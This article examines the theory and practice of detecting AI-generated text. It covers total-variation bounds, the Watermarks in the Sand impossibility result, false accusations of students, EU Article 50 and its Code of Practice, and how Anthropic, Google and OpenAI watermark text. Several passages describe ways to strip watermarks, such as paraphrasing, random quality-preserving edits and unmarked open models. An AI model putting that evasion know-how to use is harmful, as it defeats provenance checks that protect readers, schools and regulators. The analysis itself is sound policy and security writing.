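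The dispute is partly about how much text is judged at once. TV may be small between single sentences but close to 1 between whole essays, because an essay contains more evidence. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, though it won't necessarily reduce the error to zero. Desai and colleagues measured the 97% on single documents, so one text can be enough if it's long enough and nobody has disguised it.

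### Watermarks, random seeds and paraphrasers

The inventors of the green-list watermark raised a more technical objection. A language model chooses its words using a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that only looks random. With a fixed seed, the model gives one answer to each prompt. A human is extremely unlikely to write that exact answer, so TV is almost 1, and the theorem's ceiling is too high to matter.

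Sadasivan and colleagues agree that TV is almost 1 in this case, but argue that no practical detector could exploit it. To do so, the detector would have to distinguish pseudorandom choices from truly random ones without the seed, and good generators make that infeasible. They therefore define a version of TV that counts only differences that a program can find in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time exploding as texts get longer). For detectors of this kind they prove that

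$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2} + \epsilon$$

where TV is the distance for a model that makes truly random choices, and ε is a correction small enough to ignore.

This answer works for detectors that don't know the seed. A watermark detector has the key, so it can quickly find a difference that it would miss without it. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" grants that watermarking can bring the total variation distance close to 1, which puts the upper bound on detector performance near 1 too.

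The paper extends the limit to watermarks by comparing two groups of rewrites that keep a text's meaning, one by a machine and one by people. If the total variation distance (TV) between these groups is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of the human rewrites, it can flag at most 11% of the machine rewrites. If a machine paraphrased just as people do, the watermark test would therefore either miss its rewrites or flag people's too.

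The watermark's inventors responded that nobody had demonstrated such a paraphraser. The argument also depends on what "human rewriting" means. People who rewrite a watermarked text keep some of its wording, as the graduate students did, so a machine that matched them perfectly would leave traces of the watermark too. If the term instead means writing a new text with the same meaning, matching it would be much harder.

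But an attacker doesn't need to meet either standard. The paraphrasers in the experiments were not close to human, and several still removed most of the watermark. The practical case against watermarks rests on those experiments, and the theorem adds little to it.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a more direct theoretical argument. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They then prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

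- The attacker can judge whether a text is as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the watermarked one. The proof relies on the watermark having a low false positive rate, which means the test rarely flags text produced without the key. Most good answers to a prompt must then be unmarked, so an attacker who can move freely among good answers will almost certainly end up at an unmarked one.

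Unlike the TV theorem, this result doesn't require AI text to resemble human text. The attacker's task is also easier than paraphrasing, since the new text only has to be as good as the old one and may say something different. That might be enough for a student who would accept any essay that gets the same grade, but not for someone who needs to pass on a particular report.

Zhang and colleagues consider the obvious exception, a prompt with only one good answer. An attacker can't change that answer without making it worse, but it can't carry a watermark for the same reason. In their trial on news text from Llama-2-7B, the attack lowered the green-list watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the original text only slightly, though they averaged its verdicts over successful attacks alone. It is less clear whether the theorem's assumptions hold in general, and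 *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) re-examined them. Even if they hold, the theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful for keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

### Human writers who differ from one another

The TV theorem compares AI text with a single distribution of human text. But as Schnell points out, a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies the inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV to each student separately and derives three consequences.

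Suppose that 10% of students write in a way that is within a TV of 0.05 of AI text, and that a detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must flag at least 80% − 5% = 75% of the honest essays from those students, or 7.5% of all honest essays. If 10,000 students at a university each hand in one honest essay, about 750 will be falsely accused. If the university instead caps every student's false positive rate at 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Similarly, the false positive rate for a group such as second-language writers is at least the detector's TPR minus the TV between the group's pooled writing and AI text.

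Garland concludes that a varied student body limits detection even if AI models never improve, and that a better detector can't remove this limit when there is only one essay to judge. The mathematics is correct, but the 10% and the 0.05 are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values. Garland defends both figures as plausible partly by citing TV estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for GPT-3 text and attributing them to Sadasivan and colleagues. But Sadasivan and colleagues' estimates for real text were for GPT-2, with its vocabulary reduced to five groups.

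The other support is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. This was a serious failure of those detectors, but it doesn't show that the essays were close to AI text in TV, because a better detector might have told them apart. Schnell cites a later study by Jiang and colleagues in which detectors built for a graduate admissions test were nearly perfect and showed no bias against non-native writers.

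The 2026 accuracy figures suggest that people whose writing is this close to AI text are rare, at least among those whose texts researchers have tested. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags about 0.01% of human ones, Garland's first bound implies that fewer than one human writer in a thousand can be within 0.05 of AI text, even allowing for chance when errors are so few. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on real applicants' essays written before ChatGPT. The rates rose considerably when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. They could not measure how many AI essays the detectors missed.

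These averages could still hide a small group of students whom a detector flags often. Garland recommends checking for this directly by running the detector on essays known to be human-written, from each group of students and for each type of assignment, because this requires no estimate of TV.

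## Text marking in law and practice since the paper

Soheil Feizi, the senior author of the 2023 paper, also worried about false accusations. In *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, a University of Maryland article for general readers, he warned that an accusation from a teacher or publisher can do great damage and is often impossible to dispute. He urged caution about relying on detectors alone and suggested also verifying the phone number linked to a social media account or looking at patterns in how someone submits work. He didn't want to ban chatbots or give up on detectors, which he thought only needed to be harder to break, not foolproof.

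The advice has held up better than the accompanying forecast. Feizi thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would develop reliable detectors, but by 2026 the best detectors were very accurate on long, undisguised documents. In the same article, Furong Huang, who co-wrote the reply by Chakraborty and colleagues, expected detectors to improve.

It is harder to show that the paper influenced any law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, helped fund the Maryland research, but the grant doesn't show that the agency acted on the findings. EU guidance on marking AI text covers paraphrasing and the copying of watermarks, both of which the paper tested. But the part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that applies to AI providers refers only to unnamed "scientific reports". The Commission lists a consultation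 and expert studies commissioned by its AI Office as the material the drafters considered. The drafters could have learned about both problems from other research on watermarks, so the overlap doesn't show that the paper influenced them.

### From voluntary measures to Article 50

OpenAI released a trained classifier for detecting AI-generated text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In a December explainer, the law firm Cravath (2023) cited the classifier's poor results but described watermarking as "highly accurate". The Maryland researchers had reported nine months earlier that a paraphraser could defeat watermarks.

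By August 2024, OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. The company was divided over releasing them, and some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes other concerns that people could get around the watermark and that it might affect non-English speakers. Sadasivan and colleagues had already demonstrated that people could get around text watermarks, though OpenAI may well have found this independently.

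Two American measures focused on images, audio and video rather than text. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other provenance systems for audio and visual content. California's AI Transparency Act, which became law in September 2024, requires large providers to mark the images, video and audio that their systems generate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did include text, but it called for guidance on watermarking and labelling and didn't require AI companies to mark their output.

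Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that the output of generative AI systems, including text, is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and providers may take cost and the state of the art into account. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing. The Commission gives grammar correction as its example (Stan, 2026, *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*).

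Article 50(4) covers labels that readers can see. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can therefore run an AI-written article without a visible label, though the wording may still carry the AI provider's watermark.

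### What the Code of Practice asks of text

The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing is voluntary. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with Article 50, while companies that don't sign have to convince the national authorities that their own measures are good enough.

For most kinds of content, the Code requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The requirement starts at 200 tokens, about 150 words. According to the Code, current watermarks have "at least a basic level of reliability" at this length, and its drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, has also defended the threshold because she believes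 watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

The other kinds of detector are optional. One is logging, which stores a model's output for later comparison, as in the retrieval method of Krishna and colleagues. Mondaq describes an earlier draft that would have let providers rely on logging or fingerprinting where watermarks were unreliable, as with text. Under the final version, providers that use either method still need a watermark, and users must have control over what a company logs.

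The Code makes detectors that need no mark, such as trained classifiers, optional because its drafters did not consider them mature enough. That seems too pessimistic for long, undisguised text, given the accuracy that Desai and colleagues measured. But the drafters were also judging detectors for images, audio and video, and the Code requires robustness against deliberate attacks, which those accuracy figures don't measure.

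The Code deals with both of the paper's attacks on watermarks. It lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the "typical processing operations" that a marking system should survive, along with cropping an image or printing and scanning a page. Providers must also test their systems against malicious copying, removal and regeneration of marks, and measure whether the systems can recognise a mark that someone has altered to misrepresent where a text came from.

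However, the Code sets no minimum detection rate after paraphrasing and no maximum false positive rate. Its robustness requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and companies can use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A watermark that rarely survives a rewrite could comply if regulators accepted that nothing better was practical. PMARK, the sentence-level design of Huo and colleagues, may make it harder for companies to argue this, but it needs far more computation. The Code doesn't specify whether that much extra computation is reasonable.

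Because a text detector may give misleading results, companies can let only verified experts use it, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. The restriction is supposed to end once more reliable methods become standard. Until then, it also makes the detector harder to evade, since an attacker without access can't use its scores to pick the rewrite least likely to be flagged.

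### What the companies have done

Google began watermarking text before the law required it. Google DeepMind has marked Gemini's text with its SynthID method since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released an open-source version.

Anthropic uses a version of the SynthID-Text method, which, unlike the green list, leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged and replaces the random number that decides between likely words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which Claude might continue with "overcast" or "grey". A secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, instead of an ordinary random number. A detector with the key can then check whether a text's word choices fit the key.

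Claude's text did not yet carry the watermark on 14 August, when Anthropic announced that "future" Claude models would generate watermarked text. Some press accounts put the start earlier. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 12 August that marking had begun, and Stan dated it to 2 August. That date comes from Anthropic's commitment that any model launched in the EU on or after that day would support marking from launch.

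Marking therefore began after 14 August. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that watermark text, including much older ones such as Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Its detector is in private preview for eligible organisations.

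OpenAI at first marked only images, then added audio in July 2026. On 5 October it announced a text watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The company described text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". It planned to add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

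OpenAI also published test results, summarised in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

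### Proofread text

A watermark shows that a model chose some of the words in a text, which doesn't make the model its author. If someone writes an email and asks Claude to correct the grammar, the AI Act doesn't require a mark. But Anthropic builds the watermark into the model, which applies it whatever the task, and Stan concludes that the proofread email is marked anyway. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies could put an AI signature on press releases that their own staff drafted.

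According to Anthropic's explanation, this is less likely for light edits. If Claude corrects 10 words in a 400-word email, nearly all the other words are the writer's, so only a handful of word choices can carry the watermark, which would usually be too few for a detector to notice. The problem is more serious with heavy editing and with translation, where Claude chooses every word. An essay translated by Claude carries a full watermark even if every idea in it is the writer's. Conversely, a student who takes an argument from Claude and rewrites it entirely in their own words hands in an essay with no watermark.

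### Labelling, catching evasion and proving misconduct

The policy is best suited to labelling ordinary output, such as product descriptions, because most people have no reason to disguise it with the paper's attacks. A detector that finds 80 to 95% of such texts could help a company keep AI text out of its training data or researchers estimate how much of it is online. A missing mark would still prove little, since the text might be short, or come from an unmarked model or from ChatGPT outside the EU. Ordinary readers also can't check for the mark as long as companies restrict their text detectors to experts.

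The paper's warning still applies to catching people who rewrite text to deceive. OpenAI's own figure of 17% is evidence that fairly modest editing defeats its watermark most of the time. The law does make one version of the attack harder. Someone who uses Claude to paraphrase ChatGPT's text may remove OpenAI's watermark, but Claude adds its own, so the attacker needs a paraphraser that leaves no mark.

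Such paraphrasers are easy to find. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. OpenAI's API would also work, since its watermark is off by default. The Code forbids signatories from selling or promoting tools made to circumvent marks, but a general chatbot has many other purposes. The rules may therefore deter a student who copies text from one popular chatbot into another, but not someone who knows how the watermark works.

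Watermarks are least suited to proving an accusation. Suppose that 1,000 students each submit a 400-token essay and that 100 of them copied theirs from a watermarked model. A detector that has a 1% false positive rate and catches 95% of copied essays would flag 95 students who cheated and 9 of the 900 who didn't, so about one in twelve flagged students would be innocent. If the cheating students changed a quarter of the words before submitting, and detection fell to 17%, the detector would flag 17 of them and the same 9 honest students, so more than a third of those flagged would be innocent. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest students but miss more copied essays.

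A correct result can also mislead, because the student may have used the model only for permitted editing or translation, or someone may have forged the watermark. The accused student can do little to contest the finding. As ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes, only the provider with the secret key can run the test, and nobody can independently confirm the result. The Code requires providers to supply a digitally signed copy of a detection result on request. The signed copy can show that the test took place and which text it examined, but not who wrote the essay.
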